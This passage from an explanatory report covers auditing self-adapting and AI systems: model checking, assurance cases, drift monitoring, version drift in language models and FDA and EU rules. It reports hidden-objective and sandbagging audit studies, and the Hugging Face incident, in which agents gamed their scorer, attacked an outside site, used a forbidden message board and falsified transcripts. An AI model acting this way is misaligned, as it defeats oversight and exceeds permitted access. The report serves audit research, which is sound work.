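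One of the paper's two examples is a currency trading system that uses outside services and must complete at least 90% of its workflows successfully. A simplified version of its model shows how the calculation works. A market-watch service fetches exchange rates, and it succeeds with probability m. A technical-analysis service then decides whether to trade, and it succeeds with probability t. Suppose (this number is invented) that it decides to trade half the time and otherwise sends the system back to fetch new rates. An order service carries out the trade with probability o. The probability P that the workflow eventually succeeds is

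P = m × t × (½ × o + ½ × P), which gives P = ½mto ÷ (1 − ½mt).

With the paper's initial values of m = 0.976, t = 0.998 and o = 0.995, P is 94.5% and the system meets the requirement. If the reliability of the market-watch service falls to 0.9, P drops to 81.1%. A rival service with a reliability of 0.995 costs twice as much but raises P to 98.1%. In Calinescu and colleagues' experiment, ENTRUST switched to this rival in response to the same fall in reliability.

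The full model has six services with two providers each, which makes 64 configurations. The checker discards any that are too unreliable or take more than five seconds, then picks the one with the best combination of price and speed. If it can't find a suitable configuration within two seconds, the system stops placing orders so it doesn't trade on incorrect or outdated data.

The prediction is only as good as the estimates that go into it. Suppose the system estimates the market-watch service's reliability from its last 100 calls, of which 97 succeeded. The true reliability could be roughly 91% to 99%, and the simplified workflow needs at least 95.2%. The checker would report that the system met the requirement, although 100 calls are too few to establish that. An auditor should therefore ask how many observations support each estimate and how old they are.

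Calinescu and colleagues tested ENTRUST on this trading prototype and on a simulated underwater vehicle that must take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres without using too much energy. When one of the vehicle's three sensors slowed down, ENTRUST switched to another and slightly increased the speed. With its original settings, the vehicle would have taken only 13 measurements. In 120 further experiments with randomly chosen priorities and levels of energy use, ENTRUST found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and stopped the vehicle when none did. This is good evidence that the method works when its model is right, but the researchers chose the kinds of failure and ran the tests in simulation.

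A large language model doesn't fit easily into such a calculation. Its behaviour depends on an enormous number of possible texts, and nobody has a short list of states that describes it accurately. Engineers could treat it as one more service with a measured success rate, but that rate could change when people asked different questions. The number of configurations also grows quickly. Twenty services with two providers each would have more than a million, too many to check one by one in two seconds even at a thousandth of a second each.

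### Assurance cases

A model check tests a narrow claim, such as that at least 90% of workflows will succeed. Regulators in aviation, nuclear energy and medical devices often want a complete argument that a system is acceptable, with evidence for each step. Engineers call this an assurance case, or a safety case when it concerns safety.

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the structure with a heating system's software. The main claim, that the software is always safe, rests on three smaller claims: the control function is safe, the monitoring function is safe, and the two are independent. Simulation supports the claim about control, testing supports the claim about monitoring, and a formal proof supports their independence. An auditor can challenge any piece of evidence, or argue that the main claim wouldn't follow even if all three smaller claims were true.

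An ordinary assurance case becomes outdated when the system reconfigures itself. ENTRUST deals with this by leaving gaps in the argument. For the underwater vehicle, engineers can prove before the mission that the controller won't get stuck and that the vehicle stops if the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds. They can't yet prove that the vehicle will take enough measurements, because that depends on how the sensors perform in the water. Each time the controller chooses new settings, ENTRUST fills these gaps with the latest calculations and stores the new version of the case.

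This would let an auditor of the triage system open the version that the system produced when it cut the number of oxygen attempts to one, instead of reconstructing the invented cold evening from scattered records. That version would show the average session length, the options the loop evaluated and the prediction that justified its choice.

However, the assurance case would be complete and correct even though the adaptation was dangerous, because the hospital had set no requirement for complete readings. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements and the software that the loop controls are correct, and leave other methods to establish this. For the triage system, the main question was whether the requirements were complete.

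The loop also produces the evidence for its own decisions. It uses the same model to choose a configuration and to justify it, so an error in the model would affect both. A simple defence is for the auditor to compare predictions with results. If the stored case predicts that 98% of workflows will succeed and the log records that only 90% did, the auditor knows that the model, the data or the log is wrong.

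ENTRUST is one of several attempts to keep assurance cases current. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) describes others, including one that divides the case into modules when several adaptive systems work together and one that assesses how each change affects the existing argument. All of them need evidence to support the argument, and with a large learned model, it is often unclear what that evidence could be. For instance, a supplier might claim that its model has no aim besides helping patients. Test results can support this claim, but a model concealing another aim might produce the same results.

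### Searching a model for a hidden objective

To test whether auditors could discover a concealed aim, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model an objective related to reward hacking, then trained it further to conceal that objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four teams of people who did not know the objective investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

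This result is encouraging because the teams could not have learned the answer just by asking the model. But four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often audits succeed, or to separate the effect of the teams' access from that of their members' skill. Researchers also can't repeat the experiment with the same people, who now know the answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder case, in which some models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. One team investigated ten models and could not identify the sandbagging ones through black-box access alone. Several methods that examine a model's internals looked promising, but only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say such games are useful for exposing weaknesses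 in auditing methods but don't provide a reliable safety case.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the experiment many times. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the versions learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using two methods of differing strength.

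An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could always chat with the model, and most sets added one more tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The table gives some of the success rates across all the models.

| The agent's tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
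| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written openings that the model must use for its reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

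The tools that worked best overall didn't look inside the model. The white-box tools helped mainly with the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. In that group they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, though the gain was sometimes large. For example, one model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. A tool that picks out recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity raised this to 8 by highlighting concepts such as government regulation. But automatically written openings, which don't require access to the internals, raised it to 15.

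Part of the problem was that the agent used its evidence poorly. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The white-box tool detected concepts related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Trying to make models more honest was harmful because it led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

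Three features of the experiment limit how far these results weaken the case for white-box access. First, the successful black-box tools require more than an ordinary chat page, where a user can't choose the opening of the model's reply or remove the chat format. Second, none of the 13 sets included the model's training data, so the experiment didn't test that part of outside-the-box access. Third, a human expert, or a stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, might have made better use of the white-box tools.

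The scoring was also lenient, since the agent needed only one correct guess in ten. A human auditor with nine false findings out of ten would soon lose people's trust. Even so, the average success rate was 22.2% for the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for these models. The researchers had deliberately given each model a narrow fault, which may make these models easier to audit than one whose faults developed during its normal training. Finding no hidden objective with today's tools is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

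### Secrecy and security

Deeper access also carries risks for the auditee. Every additional person or computer with access gives a thief another way to reach the model's weights. A developer may have legitimate trade secrets in its training methods. To check a pattern that software learned from a hospital's patient records, an auditor would need to see those records, which the hospital must protect.

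These are good reasons to control access, but they don't justify refusing it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. Casper and colleagues think white-box and outside-the-box audits can be done with minimal security risks.

One solution is a secure facility, where auditors work on the auditee's premises and computers and take away only approved notes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that some material could be available only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This arrangement protects the weights well, but it makes the auditor depend on the auditee for computing power, working hours and help finding the right files.

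Protected computation reduces the number of people who see sensitive material. The auditor sends a test to run on the computers that hold the model or the patient records, and receives only the result, such as the share of interpreter patients in the training data who had a low priority. The auditor still needs proof that the computers used the right model and the complete records. The method also suits questions the auditor can write in advance, but many discoveries begin when somebody reads a file and notices something odd. Brundage and colleagues propose a related technique, in which an AI system summarises documents too sensitive to share. That could save a lot of reading, but the auditor would have to trust the summary.

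These methods address the objection about theft better than the objection about trade secrets, because a finding may itself reveal how a company trains its models. In that case, the auditor and the company have to agree on what to publish.

### What logs established about the Hugging Face incident

METR faced most of these problems when it investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evidence was mainly logs. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a message board they were not supposed to have.

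The researchers matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' reasoning in the transcripts also provided evidence of motive. Many agents had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked, rather than to steal answers, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Black-box tests of a finished model could not have revealed any of this.

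METR could not assume that the logs were complete. OpenAI had selected the initial transcripts, about 285, by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show what some agents did, but they exaggerate how common the behavior was. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI invited the researchers back and used a simple search for agents that had used the board to supply 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

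The researchers then drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing. With a sample of 100, even if they had found every action, as many as 3% of the messages, or about 2,000, could have come from agents outside the data. But the check is easy and convincing enough that every audit based on logs should include something like it.

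Agents had also falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scoring program rather than people. METR could not rule out better-hidden falsifications. For a self-adaptive system, this is a strong argument for keeping the log on a separate computer, where the adaptation loop can add entries but can't change existing ones. The auditor should also compare the log with records from elsewhere, such as the nurses' own notes in the triage example.

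The AI agents that did much of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers caught it making mistakes, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and could not rule out deliberate deception. Its answers also depended on how they phrased their questions. One search found that at least 20% of the agents under investigation had a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the share at around 50%. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

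The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR could not run new tests on the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. It also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, though it could ask for more data and speak to researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Investigators who can run a model can change one condition and see whether the same thing happens again, which they cannot learn from the logs of a single incident.

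OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, though they can see from those notes where the investigators thought something important was missing.

### AI Assurance Levels

Auditors with very different access can reach the same verdict. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

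| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the audit can support | Readiness in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader assessment of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
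| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | Greater confidence about the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect serious deception by the company | Conclusions that rule out such deception | Not yet feasible |

AAL-4 is especially difficult to reach because the auditor must rule out serious deception. An auditor at AAL-1 can find faults in the evidence a company provides, but one at AAL-4 must also establish that the company has not withheld a model, altered a log or run an undeclared training programme. Records of the company's computing use could help, since training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, but the auditor would need to verify those records too.

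METR's work on the Hugging Face incident is hard to assign to a single level. Its access to raw transcripts went beyond what most outside evaluators get, but it covered one incident and depended on OpenAI for the data. The employee-like access METR later obtained at Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2 because it extends to the company's wider risk assessments.

Current audits last from a few days to a few months, as with the four months in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. In six days on site, the researchers in the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, for which OpenAI provided free credits. That figure excludes the value of their own time. Auditors examining a whole company would have much more to read. Any estimate for AAL-3 or AAL-4 is speculative because the methods they require are still being developed.

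Brundage and colleagues designed the assurance levels for large AI companies, but a hospital could use the same idea and might reach a high level more easily. An auditor could install an independent recorder in the triage bay, compare its data with the hospital's log and interview everyone who can change the rules. These checks would make it difficult to hide a late oxygen reading. They would do much less to expose an unwanted aim inside a learned model bought from a supplier, so the auditor would have to report a lower level of assurance for that component.

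## When the system changes after the audit

An audit finding can be correct when it is made and false a few weeks later. Suppose an auditor finds that the triage system gives too low a rank to 22% of patients who need an interpreter and to 20% of other patients. (The hospital figures in this section are invented.) The disparity of 2 percentage points is within the limit of 5, so the system passes. The disparity then grows by 0.5 points a week, perhaps because the system retrains on records that its earlier rankings helped shape.

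After w weeks the disparity is 2 + 0.5w points, so it reaches the limit in week 6. An auditor who comes once a year returns in week 52 and finds a disparity of 28 points. If 210 patients a week need an interpreter, the system will have ranked about 1,600 more of them too low between week 6 and week 52 than if it had treated them like other patients.

More frequent audits would shorten the delay. A quarterly audit would find a disparity of 8.5 points in week 13, and an audit every four weeks would find 6 points in week 8. The auditor could also estimate how long the finding will hold by dividing the margin below the limit (3 points) by the speed of change (0.5 points a week), which gives six weeks. Nobody knows this speed in advance, but old logs may show how fast the disparity has changed before. An auditor who reports only a pass leaves out the margin, which is one of the best indicators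 of how long the finding will hold.

### Raising an alarm between audits

The hospital could measure the disparity every week, but weekly figures are noisy. With 210 patients who need an interpreter and 1,890 who do not, chance alone gives the weekly figure a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the true disparity were still 2 points and the hospital raised an alarm whenever the figure passed 5, it would have a false alarm about one week in six.

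A sequential test reduces this problem by combining the evidence from successive weeks. A popular one is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which dates from 1954. Each week the hospital updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 2 − k)

Here xₜ is the disparity measured in week t, 2 is the baseline from the audit, and k is an allowance for small fluctuations. The total starts at zero and cannot fall below it. The hospital raises an alarm when the total reaches the threshold h.

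With k = 1.5, a weekly disparity of 5 points adds 1.5 to the total, and a disparity of 3 points subtracts 0.5. If the weekly figures followed the trend exactly, the total would stay at zero through week 3, then rise to 0.5, 1.5, 3, 5, 7.5, 10.5, 14 and, in week 11, 18. The table compares four thresholds, using a standard approximation to estimate false alarms.

| Threshold h | Alarm if the figures follow the trend | Average time to a false alarm if the disparity stays at 2 |
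| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Week 6 | 11 weeks |
| 9 | Week 9 | About 2 years |
| 12 | Week 10 | About 6 years |
| 15 | Week 11 | About 18 years |

A threshold of 3 gives an alarm in the week the disparity reaches the limit, but it also gives a false alarm every eleven weeks, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously. A threshold of 9 delays the alarm by three weeks but makes false alarms rare, which seems a good trade here. Real figures scatter around the trend, so the alarm could come somewhat earlier or later.

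With the chosen allowance, the total would tend to fall back to zero even if the disparity rose from 2 to 3 points and stayed there. With a threshold of 9, the hospital would then wait about 29 weeks on average for an alarm. An alarm is evidence that the disparity has risen above 2 points, but the auditor still needs a proper sample to establish whether it exceeds 5.

Researchers have only begun to apply these charts to fairness in medicine. *KAISEN* (2026) uses CUSUM to track differences between groups of patients in clinical risk models, and describes this as an initial probe rather than a validated tool. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a simulation with 21 pairings of a model and a dataset, in which researchers had first adjusted the models to make them fairer. The monitor flagged nine pairings almost immediately because the adjustment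 had never brought them under the conventional limit of 0.1. It flagged another five at seven or eight steps into a simulated shift and never flagged the other seven. One of those seven rose from 0.010 to a peak near 0.13 but did not stay above the limit long enough to set off the alarm. The researchers chose the size of each shift, so these counts do not show how often the monitor would fail in a hospital.

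Treatment makes monitoring harder. If the system gives a patient a high rank and quick treatment prevents a crisis, the rank can look like a mistake afterwards. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) explains that treatment decisions can bias the measured accuracy in either direction, causing too many alarms or too few. The proposed remedy weights patients by how likely clinicians were to treat them as they did, which requires a preliminary study of the clinicians' decisions. The monitor also needs a good baseline. In simulations for *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), a CUSUM chart met its target false-alarm rate of 10% only as the amount of clean baseline data grew. A careful initial audit could supply such data.

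After an alarm, the auditor has to find out whether the software or its surroundings changed. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (2026) propose three measurements for this: how much an update improves a model on current data, how much performance shifts because the data changed, and how much of its earlier ability the model retains. An auditor of the triage system could do something similar by running both the June and November versions on patient data from each month. If the June version also does badly on the November data, a change in the patients is at least part of the explanation. This works only if the hospital has kept the June version.

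### Language models that change under the same name

Many organisations do not have a copy of the old version because the software is a language model that another company runs. They send requests to it over the internet and identify the model by name. In New York City, an employer can rely on a bias audit of its hiring software for up to a year, even if the software depends on such a model.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether a fairness audit of these models stays valid that long. The models decided whether to invest in a startup and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names signalled gender and one of six origins, and the universities were either elite, such as Harvard, or less prestigious, such as the University of Utah. Each model considered 216 combinations, 25 times each. Facchini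 ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 on models from five developers, making 248,400 requests in total.

The main measure was the extra money that founders from elite universities received. The study is about whether an auditor's measurement of this premium would still be right a year later. Facchini does not claim the premium is unfair, since investors might have economic reasons for it.

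Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available through the same route under the same name. Facchini requested the same dated version and used identical prompts, but the elite premium had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a premium of 0.30 for founders with French names had disappeared. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite premium was 0.38, a much smaller change than the one over the year.

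The evidence for a real change is moderate. A joint test of all nine effects that Facchini measured gave a p-value of 0.005. But the study used only 36 names, and none of the nine individual changes was significant after Facchini allowed for differences between names and for the number of tests. Facchini also had no record of which model produced the 2025 responses, and so cannot say why the same name probably gave different results.

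One possible reason is what Facchini calls version drift, in which the company keeps the same model but changes the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. According to OpenAI's documentation, changes to its infrastructure can alter a model's output a few times a year. When Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model in July 2026, it kept the same weights but changed a safety filter. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had an elite premium of 0.71 in September and 0.88 in October under the same name. Facchini ran this model only twice, too few times to rule out ordinary variation.

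The other possibility is product drift, in which the company replaces or withdraws the model behind the name. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed the switch in its changelog but not in the responses, so an organisation that never read the changelog could have kept citing its audit of the earlier model.

The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs on the original pitch, and in 33 of the 36 model-pitch combinations in the October test. But the overall pattern of the nine effects differed between the old model and its successor in all four pairs. For three of the pairs, the tests were a year apart, so Facchini cannot separate the effect of the new model from that of the passing year.

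DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its new model did so 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, however, the elite advantage shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400, so an auditor who checked only these amounts would have reported an improvement. With Mistral's models, the elite premium more than doubled when measured in standard deviations, from 0.23 to 0.51, but fell in euros, from about €24,100 to €19,700, because the new model's investments varied much less.

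### Notice periods and Facchini's remedies

Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of the five developers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. The table compares the notice they say they give before withdrawing a generally available model with what they did for the models in the study.

| Company | Stated notice | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
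| Google | None for stable models | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 was still in service |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice stated in their policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and all of them allow the provider to change or discontinue the service. Business customers may negotiate better terms than those in the public documents.

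Facchini wants every response to include the model version that produced it, and wants providers to announce changes so that auditors can retest after each one instead of on a fixed date. Organisations should use fixed versions where they can, treat a retirement notice or a redirect as a reason for a new audit, and keep their exact prompts and scoring rules. A version record seems the most useful of these proposals for the effort it takes, and it would have revealed Google's switch. It would reveal a new safety filter only if it also covered the settings around the model.

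Another proposal is to audit a whole class of models, such as a provider's successive versions, because a bias they share will probably survive an update. This works better for finding faults than for clearing a system. After 16 runs with the same result, an auditor can reasonably expect the next model to favour elite founders too. But even if several versions had passed, the next one could still introduce a new bias. If the criterion sets a numerical limit, the result also depends on the size of the effect, which can change between versions. Under a limit of 0.5 standard deviations, DeepSeek's old model would have passed with 0.24 and its successor would have failed with 0.77.

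Facchini developed the theory behind these proposals after collecting the data from the first two rounds, and was the only person to code the documents, with help from a language model. But others can easily check the notice periods, and the case for recording versions does not depend on the theory.

### Updates that leave a finding intact

Repeating a full audit after every update would be expensive. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, work out mathematically how an auditor could identify in advance which updates would not change a finding. They focus on statistical parity, which compares how often two groups receive a positive decision. In the triage room, this could be the difference between the two groups in the share of patients given high priority.

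The auditor starts with a random sample of cases and the current model's decisions on them. The owner also tells the auditor which models it might switch to, a set that Ajarra and Basu call the strategic class. The auditor then looks for models in this set whose disparity is within a tolerance ε of the current model's. Updating to any of these preserves the audited property, even if the new model differs greatly in other ways. The auditor must find one such model in a weak audit and all of them in a strong audit.

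Yan and Zhang earlier required an updated model to give the same answers as before on the auditor's test cases. Ajarra and Basu object that the test cases needed for this almost determine the whole model, so the owner could hardly change anything. Their own condition allows an owner to replace a simple formula with a neural network, for example, as long as the disparity stays the same.

For a strategic class of N models, the number of cases sufficient for a weak audit is on the order of

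n = (18 ÷ ε²) × ln(8N ÷ δ)

where δ is the accepted chance that the audit fails. Suppose the supplier names 64 possible settings for the triage system, and the auditor accepts a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure. Then n is about 66,000, or the patients of roughly 32 weeks. Adding settings is cheap, since a thousand times as many would not even double this number. Precision is expensive. With a tolerance of 1 point, the auditor would need about 1.7 million cases, or 15 years of patients. The formula covers the worst case and real audits may need fewer, but the hospital's limit is only 5 points, so a tolerance of 5 would be of little use.

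Many classes contain infinitely many models. One example is the class of all weighted sums of a patient's measurements. For infinite classes, learning theory usually relies on the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models in a class can label in every possible way. Ajarra and Basu introduce the SP dimension, which counts only the labellings that differ in how they treat the groups.

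If two patients need an interpreter and one does not, there are eight ways to assign the three of them high or low priority, but the difference between the groups' high-priority shares can take only five values: 0, ±1/2 and ±1. The SP dimension is therefore log₂ 5, or about 2.3, while the VC dimension is 3. The sample an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε², and if the dimension is infinite, no sample is large enough. Auditing parity therefore requires somewhat less information than learning the whole model, but Ajarra and Basu acknowledge that the two tasks require the same sample size up to a constant factor.

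They tested the method on data about criminal defendants and school students, replacing a simple statistical model with a neural network or a set of decision trees. With 1,000 cases, the error in the estimated disparity was about 2.3 points for the defendants and 0.8 points for the students. An error of 2.3 points would use up most of the 3-point margin in the triage example.

The method depends heavily on the owner telling the auditor which models might come next. A supplier could do this for a triage system with a fixed list of adaptations, but not for one that generates new plans while it runs. The companies in Facchini's study gave their customers no such list. The sample must also resemble the patients the updated system will meet, because an update could preserve the disparity among June's patients and change it among November's. And the audited property may be too narrow. A model that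 ranks 62% of one group and 60% of the other too low has the same 2-point disparity as the original system, but it would be dangerous in an emergency department.

### Certificates that expire by themselves

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check the faster-changing parts of an AI company more often. A thorough review once or twice a year may be enough for governance and safety culture. A new release, a training run or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Configuration and user behaviour can change so quickly that they need continuous automated monitoring.

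Under this proposal, a certificate names the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of them changes materially, the certificate is automatically flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply for an amended certificate. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system must be to count as material.

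This is a particular problem for self-adaptive software. If every adaptation suspended the certificate, the triage system might lose it several times a night, but if none did, the certificate would be worth very little. A reasonable compromise would be to certify a range of settings. The auditor could test the system with one, two and three attempts at the oxygen reading and list only the settings that met the criteria. An unlisted setting or a CUSUM alarm would then suspend the certificate.

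Changes in outcomes take longer to detect than changes in settings, which are visible at once. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the correct answer needed to judge a system may arrive late or never. A hospital may learn only days later that a patient should have ranked higher, so even continuous monitoring can lag behind events. How often the auditor returns should also depend on the risk. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) suggests less frequent reviews for systems with stable results and tight limits on harm, and closer surveillance for those near a safety threshold.

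### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) points out that regulators designed medical device approval for products that stay the same, so it doesn't suit software that keeps learning. If manufacturers needed a new authorisation for every significant update, patients might wait months for an improvement.

The FDA addresses this problem with predetermined change control plans. The agency reviews the plan as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

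A predetermined change control plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the manufacturer's method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA's guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

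A hypothetical plan for the triage system might allow the supplier to retrain the ranking model once a month. The supplier would test each new version on 5,000 cases kept out of the training data. It could release a version only if the disparity was below 4 points and the number of patients ranked too low had not risen. The plan would not cover adding a new vital sign.

Such a plan has advantages over a yearly audit because every update must pass a test before it reaches patients. But the manufacturer carries out the testing itself, using a method the FDA approved in advance. An outside auditor could add a valuable check by repeating the tests for a few randomly chosen updates.

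The quality of the tests is also uncertain. *Beyond P-Values* criticises current guidance for not specifying how to quantify safety and effectiveness over time. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) raises a newer problem, that manufacturers may use one language model to judge another and select the best update. The FDA's guidance calls for justified reference standards and separate test data, but it sets no thresholds for validating such a judge. A 2026 FDA discussion paper asks how to evaluate a machine supervisor but doesn't say what evidence an update chosen by one would need. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each of these updates, which would be safer but would remove some of the speed that makes a plan attractive.

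### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system enters the market. The assessment covers requirements such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment and emergency patient triage. Some biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated. For AI in medical devices and certain other regulated products, existing product law determines who does the assessment and requires a notified body for higher-risk devices.

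Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined and documented beforehand do not count. This resembles an FDA predetermined change control plan, except that no outsider has to approve the list of changes where providers assess themselves.

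On the cold evening, this list included the option of making only one attempt at the oxygen reading, so the supplier could argue that it had foreseen the change. If so, the change would not be a substantial modification, even though it made triage more dangerous. Suppliers therefore have an incentive to list as many options as they can. They still have to monitor their systems after sale, and *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that EU device law also requires manufacturers to keep collecting data and updating their documentation.

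*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) discusses where expected adaptation ends and substantial modification begins. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on systems whose behaviour changes while they run. The paper concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the EU AI Act. Facchini notes that the Act also sets no notice period for changes to the language model behind a high-risk system. A supplier might be held responsible for a modification it did not make and does not know about.

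The EU has postponed these duties through its Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

Both the American and the European approach rely on the manufacturer to foresee changes, but a plan can cover some changes that nobody foresaw. A manufacturer can describe a change by its content, such as "reduce the attempts from three to one", or by its result, such as "any retrained model that passes these tests". A description by result covers models that do not exist yet, but it protects patients only from harms that the tests measure.

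DeepSeek's successor model shows what such tests can miss. If a plan had limited only the difference in money between funded founders, the new model would have passed easily, even though the difference in who got funding grew almost fivefold. The triage system similarly passed its own test on the cold evening by keeping sessions short.

Even an update that corrects a mistake can do harm if people have adapted to the old version. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) describes this problem in software that controls insulin pumps. Patients and the algorithm adjust to each other, so a correct change can worsen blood sugar control. The paper recommends that developers immediately correct errors in objective physiological calculations, but either preserve estimates that adapt to the patient or change them under close monitoring.

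The paper also proposes simulation, replaying old data, and shadow execution, in which the new version runs on real data alongside the old one so that developers can compare their outputs. Shadow execution is a good way to find unexpected differences before they affect anyone, but it cannot show how people will respond to the new version, because they are still responding to the old one. In the hospital, nurses who know that the system ranks patients who need interpreters too low may move them up by hand. If an update corrects the ranking and the nurses keep moving these patients up, other patients will wait longer than they should.

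Some changes bypass the plan. A provider may alter the language model behind a product without telling the product's supplier, who then has no reason to run the tests. Changes in the patients, the law or what people consider fair do not trigger the tests either, and they can make the tests outdated. Advance approval therefore works best with a monitor that checks for harm whatever its cause, and a rule that suspends the system's permission to adapt when the monitor raises an alarm.

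Restoring the last approved version after an alarm is safe only if that version still suits the patients. If June's model does badly on November's patients, the hospital will need enough nurses to run triage without it.

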